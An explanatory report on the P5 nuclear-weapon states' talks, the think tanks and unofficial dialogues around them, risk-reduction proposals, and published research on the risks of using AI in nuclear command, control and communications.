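# Think tank research and unofficial dialogue on the P5 Process and AI in nuclear command

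## The P5 Process and the unofficial work around it

The P5 Process is a series of confidential talks on nuclear weapons among China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These five countries, the P5, are the permanent members of the UN Security Council and the only nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons but do not take part. Under the treaty, in force since 1970, members other than the P5 renounce nuclear weapons, all members get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and all undertake in Article VI to pursue disarmament in good faith. The talks grew out of a long dispute over whether the five were honouring their commitments under the treaty.

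Research institutes have worked alongside the talks for most of their history. They interview the officials, publish proposals and bring together experts from the five countries. Since about 2020, some have also studied the effects of introducing artificial intelligence into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state's nuclear forces receive warnings, orders and restraints. It includes both the early-warning radar that detects a possible missile attack and the duty officer who must judge whether the warning is real.

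### Why the five began to meet

NPT members normally hold a Review Conference every five years and usually judge it by whether they agree on a final document, which they failed to do in 2005. *The P5 Process* (Hoell 2019) traces the talks to the fear of a second failure in 2010, which the five hoped to prevent by showing the other members that they took their obligations seriously.

On 5 February 2008 the British defence secretary, Des Browne, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that Britain would host a technical meeting of the five states' nuclear laboratories on how to verify the dismantling of warheads. By the time delegations met in London on 3 and 4 September 2009, most of the participants were policy officials and the agenda had widened well beyond verification (Hoell and Persbo 2020, *Overcoming disunity*). Browne later told a House of Lords committee, in evidence that Hoell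 quotes, that the intention had been to create a dynamic for disarmament but the outcome was a "cartel" whose members agreed on little except why they needed nuclear weapons.

One state at a time coordinates the process and hosts its formal conference. After London, the conference met in Paris (2011), Washington (2012), Geneva under a Russian chair (2013), Beijing (2014), London again (2015) and Washington again (2016). Relations then soured, and the process continued only through lower-level meetings: France did not host the conference it had offered for 2017, and Russia convened none in 2018. China took over as coordinator in July 2018 and held a conference in Beijing in January 2019. Britain hosted the next in February 2020. In recent years the chair has changed hands around late summer. Russia took it in August 2023 and was due to pass it to China a year later, according to the Primakov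 Center (2024), a Moscow institute that ran meetings alongside the Russian chairmanship. Britain followed in September 2025 and France in the summer of 2026.

### What they discuss, and why so little comes out

Formal conferences are the visible part of the P5 Process, but senior officials also meet on the margins of NPT preparatory sessions and of the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Ambassadors in Geneva meet as needed, and a British ambassador in Vienna started monthly dinners on peaceful nuclear energy.

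The agenda has changed less than international conditions have. Since 2009, the five have repeatedly discussed their nuclear doctrines (each government's account of when and why it would use nuclear weapons), the nuclear test ban and a proposed treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons. Since 2013, they have also regularly discussed a protocol to the treaty that makes Southeast Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone. A Chinese-led working group spent years on a shared glossary. Its first edition, in 2015, disappointed many other governments because it borrowed a number of definitions from existing glossaries.

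The P5 now mainly discuss doctrine and strategic risk reduction, meaning measures that make nuclear use less likely without necessarily cutting arsenals. The European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), in its instalment on Britain, is fairly bleak about both. The doctrine exchanges had remained formal presentations, and the five had mostly listed what they saw as the causes of risk, on which they are unlikely to agree. Russia and, to a lesser extent, China had resisted new measures, though both had recently been willing to discuss specific types. Behind this is a disagreement about what risk reduction should involve. In a Chinese policy paper reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Policies of NWSs* (2026), Beijing calls on nuclear-weapon states to reduce risk by giving up deterrence policies based on using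 nuclear weapons first. Governments whose deterrence depends on keeping that option would have to change their doctrine to meet this demand, and agreeing to a measure such as a hotline would not be enough.

The P5 states publish little partly because any joint text needs all five signatures. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Editorial Preface* (2026), which introduces a collection of NPT documents, dates the last of the regular joint positions to 2016. Since then, the only public record has often been a press release from the state holding the chair. China's release on an expert meeting in Dubai on 4 December 2024, reprinted in the center's *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament (CBND)* (2026), mentions a "candid discussion on nuclear doctrines" but does not report what anyone said about them.

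Officials also defend the secrecy on its merits. Several told Hoell that the most valuable part of the glossary work was the terms the five could not agree on, because the disagreements revealed how the others think. That is plausible, but when Hoell pressed for examples, none of the officials could recall the national positions on any disputed term because it had been too long since the last meeting. Other officials rejected the charge of secrecy and pointed to the briefings they have given since 2015 to a group of non-nuclear-weapon states that had asked for them. Either way, researchers are in an awkward position, because much of what outsiders know about the inside of the P5 Process comes from interviews with people they cannot name.

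### Official and unofficial tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks, such as those in Dubai, involve only officials. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with outside experts. In October and November 2019, for example, the European Leadership Network and King's College London brought experts and government officials from all five countries to two workshops ahead of the London conference. Track 2 talks have no serving officials acting for their governments. A typical example is the US-British-French dialogue that the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington has run since 2009 with one British and one French institute (CSIS 2026). Most of its experts are former senior officials, which is common in Track 2 and part of its appeal, since they know what a ministry could accept and whom to call afterwards.

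The P5 states have also set up an unofficial dialogue of their own, the Young Professionals Network, which they decided to launch at a meeting in December 2021 under French leadership. CSIS's *P5 Young Professionals Network* page describes a group of 15 members from universities and think tanks, three per country, with an age limit of 40 agreed by the five governments. The network's independence varies with the chair. During Russia's turn, it met under the auspices of the Russian foreign ministry, with sessions in Bishkek and in Glion, Switzerland, while a Moscow institute, the Center for Energy and Security Studies, started a parallel track for established experts and former officials.

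### From the 2022 statement to the Shenzhen summit

The most quoted product of the five is their statement of 3 January 2022, which the White House published as *Joint Statement by the United Nations Security Council Permanent Members* (2022). In it, they affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and called avoiding war among themselves and reducing strategic risks their foremost responsibilities. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had endorsed the same sentence in 1985, but the five had never affirmed it together before, as Moniz and Nunn (2022) pointed out in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement*. Seven weeks after the joint statement, Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the Western members have since kept their dealings with Moscow limited and mostly below senior level.

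Britain took the chair of the P5 Process in September 2025 and convened two meetings by the end of the year, on doctrine, perceptions of risk and practical steps to reduce risk. In February 2026 New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired without a successor.

The Review Conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026. France, as the incoming chair, used the occasion to announce what it would support. The list in France's *Statement by the Minister* (2026) has five items:

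- measures to reduce strategic risks
- a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons
- entry into force of the test-ban treaty
- discussions on strategic stability, on condition that they allow for the much smaller French and British arsenals
- more transparency in the national reports that NPT members submit

On 1 May France presented the same list as a roadmap and added that the work on risk should include non-nuclear-weapon states. AI is not among the minister's five items, although three weeks earlier the European Leadership Network had urged the P5 states to begin structured talks on it.

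The conference closed on 22 May without an agreed final document. BASIC's *Broken Promises on Disarmament* (2026) counts it as the third such failure in a row. The chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles and still could not get consensus, according to Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The French delegation's closing remarks, *Statement by Ambassador Anne Lazar-Sury* (2026), nonetheless said the five had committed to launching a substantive dialogue on building confidence and reducing strategic risks, and to examining risk-reduction measures that could contribute directly to disarmament. The remarks are France's own summary of the five governments' commitments and give no dates for them.

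France's minister and ambassador both said that France would take over the chair "this summer", without giving a date. France was in the chair by the week of 5 October, when officials of the five met in New York on the sidelines of the First Committee. None of the governments had announced the meeting. Several diplomats described it anonymously to the Arms Control Association's journal, *Arms Control Today*, which published the account as *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). By November, no government had said publicly what the officials discussed or agreed. The atmosphere was probably tense, because on 8 October a senior US arms control official, speaking at a public event at the UN, repeated the American charge that China had carried out a nuclear test explosion in 2020.

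Six weeks later, three of the five states bypassed the process. The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced talks among their three countries on lowering nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They repeated the 1985 sentence but laid out no steps, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The new dialogue excludes Britain and France, the current chair of the P5 Process, but it has the backing of heads of state, who have never attended a P5 Process session. It is too early to tell whether it will leave the five-way talks without a purpose or give them something to work on. Institutes that have spent years addressing proposals to five governments may find that the important talks now involve only three of them.

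### Five institutes

The European Leadership Network (ELN) is an independent non-governmental organisation in London with nearly 200 members, described as past, present and future European leaders. It publishes policy papers and runs dialogues, and has said that one of its groups hopes to convince the P5 states to adopt risk-reduction measures and hold a regular dialogue on them.

The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) is also a non-governmental organisation, though it grew out of a 2010 initiative by the Austrian foreign ministry. The James Martin Center, part of the Middlebury Institute in California, runs it. The VCDNP does research and training and hosts closed-door meetings for the diplomats posted in Vienna.

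UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, is an autonomous institute within the UN, based in Geneva and funded largely by voluntary contributions from governments. It publishes research and brings together states and experts, but its papers do not commit the UN or its members to anything.

The Swedish parliament established the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) as an independent foundation in 1966, and the Swedish state still partly funds it. SIPRI is best known for its data on arsenals and military spending, and also does longer studies of weapons technology.

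The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a private, non-profit think tank based in Washington. Its scholars write policy research, and it helps build expert networks, including one for young professionals from the Euro-Atlantic region that it founded with the Nuclear Threat Initiative in 2014. It is easy to confuse with Carnegie Corporation of New York, a separate foundation that the industrialist Andrew Carnegie also endowed. The Corporation makes grants, including for nuclear policy research, so if a report names the Corporation, it usually funded the work.

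### How outside work reaches officials, and how to tell

The simplest route is consultation. Hoell and Persbo spoke to more than 60 officials and experts over ten months, and such interviews carry ideas in both directions. Sometimes a government seeks advice itself. Experts told Hoell that Beijing had worried that the Southeast Asian protocol would hamper its submarine patrols in the South China Sea, but that policy analysts it asked to study the issue had reported that the fear was groundless. Hoell treated the Chinese concern as resolved, but France was talking in May 2026 about moving towards signing the protocol.

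Researchers can also reach governments through working papers and side events at Review Conferences. A delegation can adopt an institute's proposal and include it in a working paper. At side events, held in the same building between the formal sessions, researchers can speak to diplomats directly. France planned to use both working papers and side events in 2026 in its work with non-nuclear-weapon states, according to the companion commentary on France in the European Leadership Network series. The most direct route is a dialogue that the chair backs, such as the Young Professionals Network or the 2019 workshops, which the British Foreign Office funded shortly before Britain hosted the London conference.

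Outside experts may, however, have access to officials without influencing them. To show influence, one needs an official document or speech that cites the outside work, wording that passed from it into an agreed text, or an agenda that officials changed because of it. Publishing a paper before a decision does not prove influence, since officials may have had the idea first or taken it from somewhere else. For example, an institute that had urged the five to reaffirm that nuclear war cannot be won could point to those words in the 2022 statement, but they originated with Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985.

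On the European Leadership Network's project page, *The P5 Process*, the organisers state that their recommendations from the 2019 workshops "helped to inform the official P5 Process meeting agenda". This is quite believable, since the host government funded the workshops. But the five states had agreed a work plan in Beijing in January 2019, months before the workshops, and it already covered doctrine, the glossary and fissile material. An agenda item that was new in London and that an official credited to the workshops would settle the matter. Institutes also have to report impact to their funders, which is a reason to want confirmation from someone else.

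This standard will miss some influence, because an official who takes an idea into a closed meeting leaves no citation, and the P5 Process consists largely of closed meetings. The lack of a trace therefore leaves influence unproven but does not rule it out. The European Leadership Network's April commentary warned the five governments against assuming that the findings of Track 2 dialogues reach the officials who need them. It proposed that the organisers regularly brief the governments on their results directly.

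## Consultations and policy papers on reducing nuclear risk among the five

Much of the outside research on the P5 Process is based on interviews and meetings with officials and experts. These are a good way to learn how officials see each other's policies, but a poorer guide to what a government would agree to, because officials don't commit their ministries to anything in an interview.

### Consultations around the London conference

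King's College London and the European Leadership Network (ELN) ran a joint project in 2019 and 2020, funded by the British Foreign Office. After two workshops in autumn 2019, they issued a short memo, the ELN's *Policy Recommendations* (2019). In February 2020 they led a session for outside experts as part of the official London conference. Heather Williams of King's and Shatabhisha Shetty of the ELN published the full report that June.

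The people consulted agreed that the United States and Russia should extend New START and that the five should tell other governments more about their forces and intentions. They disagreed on what risk reduction means. China treats its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first as a reasonable first step, while France could say that the doctrine talks already cover much of the subject. Some matters, such as missile defence, seemed too sensitive to discuss in a group of five.

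Williams and Shetty made 17 recommendations. They wanted the five to promise not to enlarge their arsenals, to hold yearly summits of their leaders, and to discuss what a "zero-yield" moratorium on nuclear testing rules out. They also asked for a new version of the Reagan-Gorbachev statement on nuclear war, which the five issued in January 2022. The other proposals have made little progress. Several of the five are expanding or modernising their arsenals, and their leaders have never met in this format. Testing is still in dispute, as the United States has accused China of conducting a nuclear test in 2020.

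The MacArthur Foundation in the United States funded Hoell and Persbo's interviews, which overlapped with this project. Officials from all five states told them the doctrine talks were immensely valuable for clearing up misunderstandings. When outsiders at the London conference asked for an example, the officials declined to give one, probably to avoid embarrassing a colleague. Hoell and Persbo suggested that the five give the next Review Conference three examples in writing. They also wanted each state to answer the same three questions in one joint document: what its nuclear weapons are for, how its forces serve that purpose, and when it would consider using them.

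The interviews also showed how much the five suspect one another. Western officials worried that China was the only one of the five that had not declared a halt to producing fissile material for weapons. One Russian expert estimated that China had 1,600 to 1,800 warheads, when the usual estimates were 240 to 300. Hoell and Persbo proposed that the five regularly tell each other how much fissile material they produce for weapons. For later years, they suggested a crisis hotline linking all five and an agreement on handling dangerous military incidents, modelled on American-Soviet agreements of the 1970s and 1980s.

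Little of this has led to visible follow-up. Hoell and Persbo recommended making the doctrine talks permanent, but the five had already announced this in February 2020, five months before the report came out. The talks were still a series of formal presentations in 2026, when Sahil Shah made another proposal for loosening the format in the European Leadership Network commentary on Britain. He suggested that each state describe how it understands another's doctrine and let that state correct the description.

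### The working group and the 2022 statement

Around the treaty's fiftieth anniversary in 2020, 141 security experts from 30 countries signed the European Leadership Network (ELN)'s *Appeal for P5 states to reduce nuclear weapons risk*. It called for a regular P5 panel on strategic risk reduction, which came close to what the governments later did. From June 2020 to December 2021, the ELN and a French institute, the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique, tested ideas with officials and experts from all five states and some non-nuclear-weapon states. *Working paper on strategic risk reduction* (Hoell, 2022), published on 19 January 2022, summarises the results and does not name a funder.

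The two institutes wanted a standing working group of senior officials. It would first settle what the five mean by "strategic" risks and then adopt a programme of measures for the next review cycle, such as hotlines and risk reduction centres. They also proposed regular exchanges with non-nuclear-weapon states, and either a joint declaration against nuclear war or a commitment to give nuclear weapons a smaller role in military doctrine.

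Hoell wrote that the five had already adopted some of these ideas, including the working group and the declaration. They made both decisions before the paper was published, although officials could have heard the ideas during the consultations. The claim about the working group is generous, because the institutes had asked for a senior group. In December 2021 the five instead added strategic risk reduction to the remit of their existing group on doctrines, as a "separate but related" topic. Even in 2026, according to Shah, Britain was wary of raising the level of the talks while the war in Ukraine continued.

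In a 2022 speech to the Conference on Disarmament, France listed the joint paper on strategic risk reduction among the results of its chairmanship (United Nations, 2023). It also praised the dialogue with civil society at the five's Paris conference. Outside experts therefore had access at about the right time, and it is fairly likely that the consultations helped, though the evidence for this comes mostly from the institutes that ran them.

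At least two parties claim credit for the declaration. According to *Nuclear war to prevent, arms race to avoid* (2022), published by the Russian think tank PIR Center, Russia initiated the declaration, and the foreign ministry's spokeswoman confirmed this. It built on a bilateral statement Russia and the United States adopted in Geneva in June 2021. The European Leadership Network describes Britain and France as the holdouts and recounts its campaign to persuade them, including a private letter to President Macron in December 2021 signed by members from across Europe.

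These accounts are compatible, since Russia may have proposed the text while the ELN pressed the French and British governments, which were slow to accept it. If so, the ELN only added pressure at a late stage, because the words were Reagan and Gorbachev's and the initiative was Russian. But France and Britain also had to consider their American allies, and without testimony from a French or British official there is no way to tell how much the letter mattered.

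### "Nuclear" or "strategic" risks

The word "strategic" in these titles is contentious because NPT members disagree about whether the five should work on nuclear risks or on strategic risks more broadly. The choice affects who has to change what.

Non-nuclear-weapon states tend to favour the narrower term. The Stockholm Initiative, a group of such states, submitted a "nuclear risk reduction package" to the Review Conference. In the Government of Sweden's *Press statement fifth ministerial meeting*, the Initiative's ministers asked for openness about arsenals and a smaller role for nuclear weapons in defence policy. Their reasoning is that the danger comes from the weapons and the plans for using them, so these are what should change. Many of these governments also worry about accidents and unauthorised launches, which can happen without any dispute among the five.

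The five chose the term "strategic" for their joint paper of December 2021, and the ELN and its French partner adopted it. They argue that a nuclear war would most likely grow out of a conventional one, so talks confined to nuclear forces would address the danger too late. This argument is persuasive up to a point, but the term has no obvious limit. Russia wants to discuss the whole "strategic equation" among the five and the root causes of risk. China also wants to deal with root causes first, which it believes would require large American concessions. A wide agenda can therefore become a reason to put off a hotline until the great powers have settled their differences.

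The two camps differ less in the measures they propose than in the terms they use. The ELN's working paper took its proposals for hotlines and risk reduction centres directly from the Stockholm Initiative's package.

Wilfred Wan offered a more exact way to divide up the problem in *Nuclear Risk Reduction: A Framework for Analysis*, which UNIDIR published in 2019. Wan's framework has four types of nuclear use, which Baklitskiy and Opatowski (2024), in *Nuclear Risks*, describe as follows:

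- doctrinal use, which follows a state's declared policy, usually by way of retaliation, allowing for whatever the policy leaves vague
- escalatory use, in a crisis or a conflict, whether or not doctrine provides for it
- unauthorised use, by rogue officials or non-state groups, including with a stolen or crude device
- accidental use, through technical malfunction and related human error

The types overlap, but distinguishing them helps match measures to dangers. A hotline can help clear up a false alarm, but it does little about a leader who has decided to use a weapon as doctrine allows, and nothing about a stolen weapon.

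UNIDIR tested the framework in 2023 with 14 senior non-governmental experts from the five countries, some of them former officials, at a two-day retreat in Montreux. The Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland supported the project. Under the meeting's rules, nobody could attribute a remark to a named person. The experts described their governments' thinking but did not speak for their governments.

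Chinese, Russian and American participants mostly feared specific actions another state might take. The Russians' top concern, for instance, was a disarming strike that combined nuclear and conventional weapons. The French and British worried more about problems with the system as a whole, such as the erosion of norms of restraint. Participants also reported growing fear of intentional nuclear use, for the first time in a long while.

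That last finding is awkward for much of the P5 agenda, which focuses on inadvertent escalation. Experts at the retreat suggested that this risk gets so much attention because it suits how the nuclear-weapon states see themselves, and because they can address it with familiar tools, such as notifications and military contacts, without changing their forces or giving up the ambiguity on which deterrence relies. The experts still recommended several of these tools, along with limits on arsenals and exercises, and thought the norm against using nuclear weapons was the best place to start. Wan's framework has clearly been useful to researchers, but its use at a UNIDIR event does not show that any of the five governments has adopted it.

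### Crisis communication and escalation across domains

The VCDNP is known mainly for training and closed meetings, but it has also published a substantial study of risk reduction among the five. For *Reimagining Risk Reduction* (2025), which the Swiss and German foreign ministries funded, Sokov, Shah and colleagues interviewed senior officials from the United States, Britain and Russia. Their acknowledgements list no Chinese or French interviewees. For Beijing's position, they had to rely on other material, such as official Chinese papers and the unofficial dialogues in which they take part.

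They found that the existing measures address a kind of war that is no longer the most likely. The United States and the Soviet Union designed them during the Cold War so that neither would mistake some event for an all-out missile attack. States therefore notify each other of ballistic missile launches but not of long-range cruise missile launches, which militaries now carry out routinely. Communication links are bilateral and have gaps, so no leader among the five can quickly and securely reach all four counterparts, let alone several at once.

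Sokov and colleagues proposed a network that could connect any two of the five, or all of them, and carry notifications, questions and clarifications. NATO headquarters, India and Pakistan could join later. The study describes AI as a threat to the network because forged audio or video could make a government doubt that a message is genuine.

One objection to a hotline is that governments may not answer it. For several months after the invasion of Ukraine, the Russian military refused repeated calls from the Pentagon, and the Chinese military has also ignored American calls for long periods. Beijing has described such guardrails as "conflict enablers" because it thinks they make aggressive American policies less risky. Sokov and colleagues reply that the five need to get into the habit of communicating in quiet times. The American and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres offer some support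 for this, as according to Shah they have never been out of contact since they opened. However, those centres mostly handle routine notifications, and Sokov and colleagues think Moscow would have been just as unresponsive if Washington had used them to talk about Ukraine. The network would probably work best against honest misunderstandings, because a government that benefits from its adversary's uncertainty has little reason to use it.

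To win over Russia and China, the study recommends a bargain like one struck in the early 1970s. The Soviet Union wanted general principles of conduct before practical measures, and the United States accepted some vague principles to get the measures. Russia and China take a similar position today. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because the principles did not prevent the conflicts in Angola and the Horn of Africa that helped to end détente.

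The proposal's main advocates so far have been the people who wrote it. Shah, who co-wrote the VCDNP study, urged Britain in the April 2026 ELN commentary to seek secure links between all five national command authorities, starting by mapping existing channels. The five have announced no such network. Sokov and colleagues had warned that there would be no new concrete steps for a while.

Better links among the five would also do little about a crisis started by someone outside the group. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan 2026), a SIPRI paper supported by the Global Challenges Foundation, examines this problem using published sources and no interviews. Its leading example is Operation Spider Web of June 2025, in which Ukraine attacked airfields across Russia with 117 drones trained with the help of AI. Each drone reportedly cost a few thousand dollars at most. Ukraine was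 apparently targeting aircraft that had been launching cruise missiles at it, but an estimated 10 to 13 of the bombers put out of action could also carry nuclear weapons.

Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, had thus damaged Russia's nuclear forces in a conventional war. Russia had to judge whether Ukraine had meant to do so and whether Western states had helped. Western help matters because in 2024 Russia widened its doctrine to allow nuclear use against a non-nuclear state that commits aggression with a nuclear state's support. Some Russian commentators called for a nuclear response, but officials did not, and there was none. The episode shows that this route to escalation exists. It also shows that a nuclear-armed state can suffer such an attack without using nuclear weapons, though one case is not enough to judge how often that would happen.

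Wan applies the same reasoning to cyber operations and to satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. These areas have so little precedent that attacker and target may judge the same act differently. Wan wants states to map such scenarios together and to update their old agreements on military incidents, as Norway and Russia did in 2021 when they extended theirs to deep-sea remotely operated vehicles. Wan also suggests building on American-Russian discussions from 2021 about putting nuclear command systems off limits to cyber operations.

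Wan proposes starting the more detailed talks among like-minded states, including allies. This is realistic, but the dangerous misreadings are between adversaries, who would join last. Wan had named the 2026 Review Conference as an opportunity to start, but it produced no agreed document that could be checked for the paper's influence.

### The Young Professionals Network

The governments have their own source of outside ideas, the Young Professionals Network. It has no publicly known permanent organiser. The state chairing the P5 Process facilitates it, and CSIS handled the call for American members, who had to hold a relevant master's degree. According to CSIS, the network aims to increase openness by the five, develop new ideas for strategic risk reduction, and build a lasting community of young specialists.

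The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the passage in Britain's national report where the government takes credit for facilitating the network as chair. The passage mentions generating new ideas but doesn't name any. No paper or recommendations by the network appear to be public, so its ideas can't be compared with what the five later decided, though its members may well have briefed officials in private. The more certain benefit is that 15 people who could one day advise their governments have met, which is useful when there is so little senior contact among the five.

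### Risk reduction and disarmament

Many non-nuclear-weapon states and campaigners suspect that this work lets the five appear active while they keep their weapons. A hotline does not reduce the number of warheads, so by itself it does nothing to meet Article VI. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* asked the 2026 conference to call for negotiations on ending the arms race to begin before the end of the year. After the conference failed, an expert comment on Wired-Gov, *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), partly blamed the five's resistance to serious discussion of disarmament.

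There is evidence that risk reduction can crowd out disarmament. In *European and P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Dall'Arche, Doyle and colleagues, 2026), Carmen Wunderlich finds that Germany has turned towards risk reduction and confidence-building since 2022, while multilateral disarmament has lost political weight. In the chapter on Italy, Federica Dall'Arche writes that risk reduction and the prevention of miscalculation are probably the only feasible areas for cooperation.

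Supporters of risk reduction mostly accept the principle behind the complaint. Williams and Shetty wrote that risk-reduction measures are interim steps and cannot replace disarmament, and the Stockholm Initiative's ministers present them as a way of advancing it. Sokov and colleagues add that risk reduction often made arms control easier to achieve during the Cold War. Progress was slow, however, as the first hotline dates from 1963 and the world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s.

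The reply is a sound defence of the measures, since preventing a nuclear war is worth doing whatever happens to arsenals, but it does not answer the suspicion about motives. The five could address that suspicion by choosing measures that also concern the size of their forces, such as the promise not to build up or the exchange of figures on fissile material. Both were proposed in 2020, and there is no public sign that the five have taken up either.

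## Reviews of published sources on AI in nuclear command

Officials rarely discuss how their own nuclear command systems work, so researchers studying AI in NC3 rely more on published sources than on interviews. They read doctrines, speeches, military journals and industry news to work out what governments use or want. The ELN did this for all five states in 2023, and SIPRI has published on the subject since at least 2019. This research covers what AI could do in NC3 and how it could go wrong well, but provides much less information about what any state has installed.

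### Fixed rules and deep learning

Nuclear command has used AI since the Cold War, if the term covers rule-based automation. In a rule-based system, engineers specify what the machine should do, such as report a launch when a satellite detects a heat source of a certain brightness on a certain path. Such a system is predictable, and engineers can find out why it raised an alarm, but it works badly in situations they did not foresee. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack.

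In deep learning, engineers don't write the rules, but use a training process that adjusts the numerical settings of a neural network until its outputs match a large set of examples. The network can then pick out patterns in images or sound that no engineer could spell out, but it is hard to tell why it gave a particular answer. A SIPRI background paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh (2024) describes a more recent development, foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers train on vast amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. They include the language models behind chatbots. A government that admits to using AI in NC3 may therefore mean anything from a decades-old set of rules to a language model.

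### What AI would do in each part of NC3

Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, sorted the uses that governments and experts are considering by function. In early warning, AI would use data from satellites, radars and other sensors to judge whether missiles are coming, how many, and where they are heading. It could do this faster than people, leaving leaders more time to decide. But it could also mistake a natural event for a launch, or miss a real launch. Developers have no recordings of a nuclear attack, so they must train the AI on simulated data, and nobody can be sure that a real attack would look like the simulation.

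AI in intelligence systems could use satellite images, intercepted signals and sonar recordings to spot preparations for a launch or track submarines and mobile missile launchers. It is weak at judging intentions, because images of missiles leaving their garrison can look the same whether the missiles are leaving for war or for an exercise.

Decision-support systems would combine the warning and the intelligence into a summary, a forecast or a list of options for a commander or head of state. They could save hours of work and reduce mistakes caused by fatigue. Their output could also present false information as certain or omit an important detail. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine more than the evidence warrants, makes such errors harder to catch, especially when there is little time. The wording of even a correct summary can push a leader towards escalation.

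In communications, AI would monitor the networks, detect intrusions and route messages around damaged links. Most failures would be minor, though a system that blocked a genuine order to stand down could do great harm. In targeting, AI would use sensor images and flight data to identify targets and guide missiles past defences. This would improve accuracy, but an error could send a conventional missile into a site that the adversary considers part of its nuclear forces.

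All these functions are vulnerable to deliberate attack, which UNIDIR has studied in its work on military AI. Ioana Puscas's 2023 UNIDIR report, *AI and International Security*, examines the risks as groundwork for confidence-building measures, steps such as notifications that help states trust each other's conduct. SIPRI's researchers, citing the report, say an adversary could corrupt a model so that it misjudges threats, extract secret data from it, or disable it at a crucial moment. The report covers military AI in general, so it cannot show how exposed any nuclear system is. Saltini suggested that UNIDIR or the UN's disarmament office could collect each P5 state's fears about the others' use of AI in nuclear forces.

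### Why one alarm is weak evidence

A short calculation shows why even a very accurate warning system needs a second source. The numbers are only an illustration and do not describe any real system. Suppose that the chance of an attack at the moment of a check is 1 in 100,000, that the system detects 99.9% of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks when there is no attack. The probability of an attack, given an alarm, is then:

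(0.00001 × 0.999) / (0.00001 × 0.999 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.01

In 100,000 checks there would be about one real attack and 100 false alarms, so an alarm means about a 1% chance of attack. If a second, independent system with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, the probability rises to about 91%, because independent systems seldom give false alarms at the same time. If the second system only repeats the first one's data, the probability stays at about 1%.

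The United States identifies an attack from several independent sensors, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025). AI can make it hard to tell whether warnings are independent. Two screens may show the same warning because both depend on one model or one satellite feed, and a model that merges data from many sensors into a single assessment may hide whether the sensors agreed.

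The starting assumption matters just as much. If leaders in a crisis already put the chance of attack at 1 in 100, a single alarm raises their estimate to 91%, even though the system is no more reliable than before.

### Saltini's comparison of the five

The US State Department funded the ELN study. Outside experts compiled four annotated bibliographies for it, on China, France, Russia and the UK, and Saltini researched the United States separately, using public documents. Workshop participants then discussed the results and used two tabletop exercises to work through crises involving AI.

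Officials or experts in all five states see value in AI for early warning, intelligence, decision support and communications, but worry that operators will trust faulty outputs. They also fear that an adversary will adopt AI first, which gives each state a reason to adopt systems before they are ready. Saltini inferred from the public record that none of the five accepts full automation of nuclear decisions.

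The five states differ mainly in what they are willing to explain. The United States is the most open and explicitly wants a human in the loop. Britain and France also insist on human involvement but say little about AI in their nuclear forces. In France, experts see the technology as too immature for doctrine, and the debate on deterrence is traditionally conservative. Chinese official documents support human control of weapons but don't specify nuclear ones, and Russia is vaguer still. For Russia, Saltini's survey of uses by function relies entirely on experts. Saltini also expects doctrine to shape demand, so that a state planning only to retaliate would put more into warning and surviving a first strike. This is reasonable but largely deduced from doctrine, since there is little evidence of what the states have bought.

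Saltini proposed rating any AI model that a state considers for NC3. One part of the rating covers how transparent and reliable the model is, how well it performs, how many kinds of task it can handle and how it improves with more data and computing power. The other part covers where in NC3 it would be used and how much it would do without people. Routing communications counts as low impact, analysing sensor data as moderate, suggesting actions in a crisis as high and autonomous retaliation as very high.

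This checklist is useful, but it is not yet a scoring system because it doesn't weight its items, so two governments could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Rating sensor analysis as only moderate is also questionable, because a false report of a launch could start there.

The rating was meant to support Saltini's proposed moratorium, under which the five states would keep the riskiest models, especially language models and other foundation models, out of the most sensitive parts of NC3. In the report, the moratorium would last until such models are "entirely interpretable" and their technological risks solved, which may never happen. The summary of Saltini's recommendations on the ELN website sets an easier condition, that states agree on a framework for assessing risk, which they could do while the models remained opaque. Under either version, states would find it very hard to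 check what software the others run in their most secret systems.

In November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, Saltini considered language models too unreliable and opaque for critical functions. Models have since become far more capable, and can carry out long technical tasks on their own and use other software to check their results. This weakens the objection that they are unreliable, although good performance in ordinary work is limited evidence of how they would perform in a nuclear crisis. The objection that they are opaque has weakened less, because researchers can trace some of what happens inside models but nobody can fully explain a model's output.

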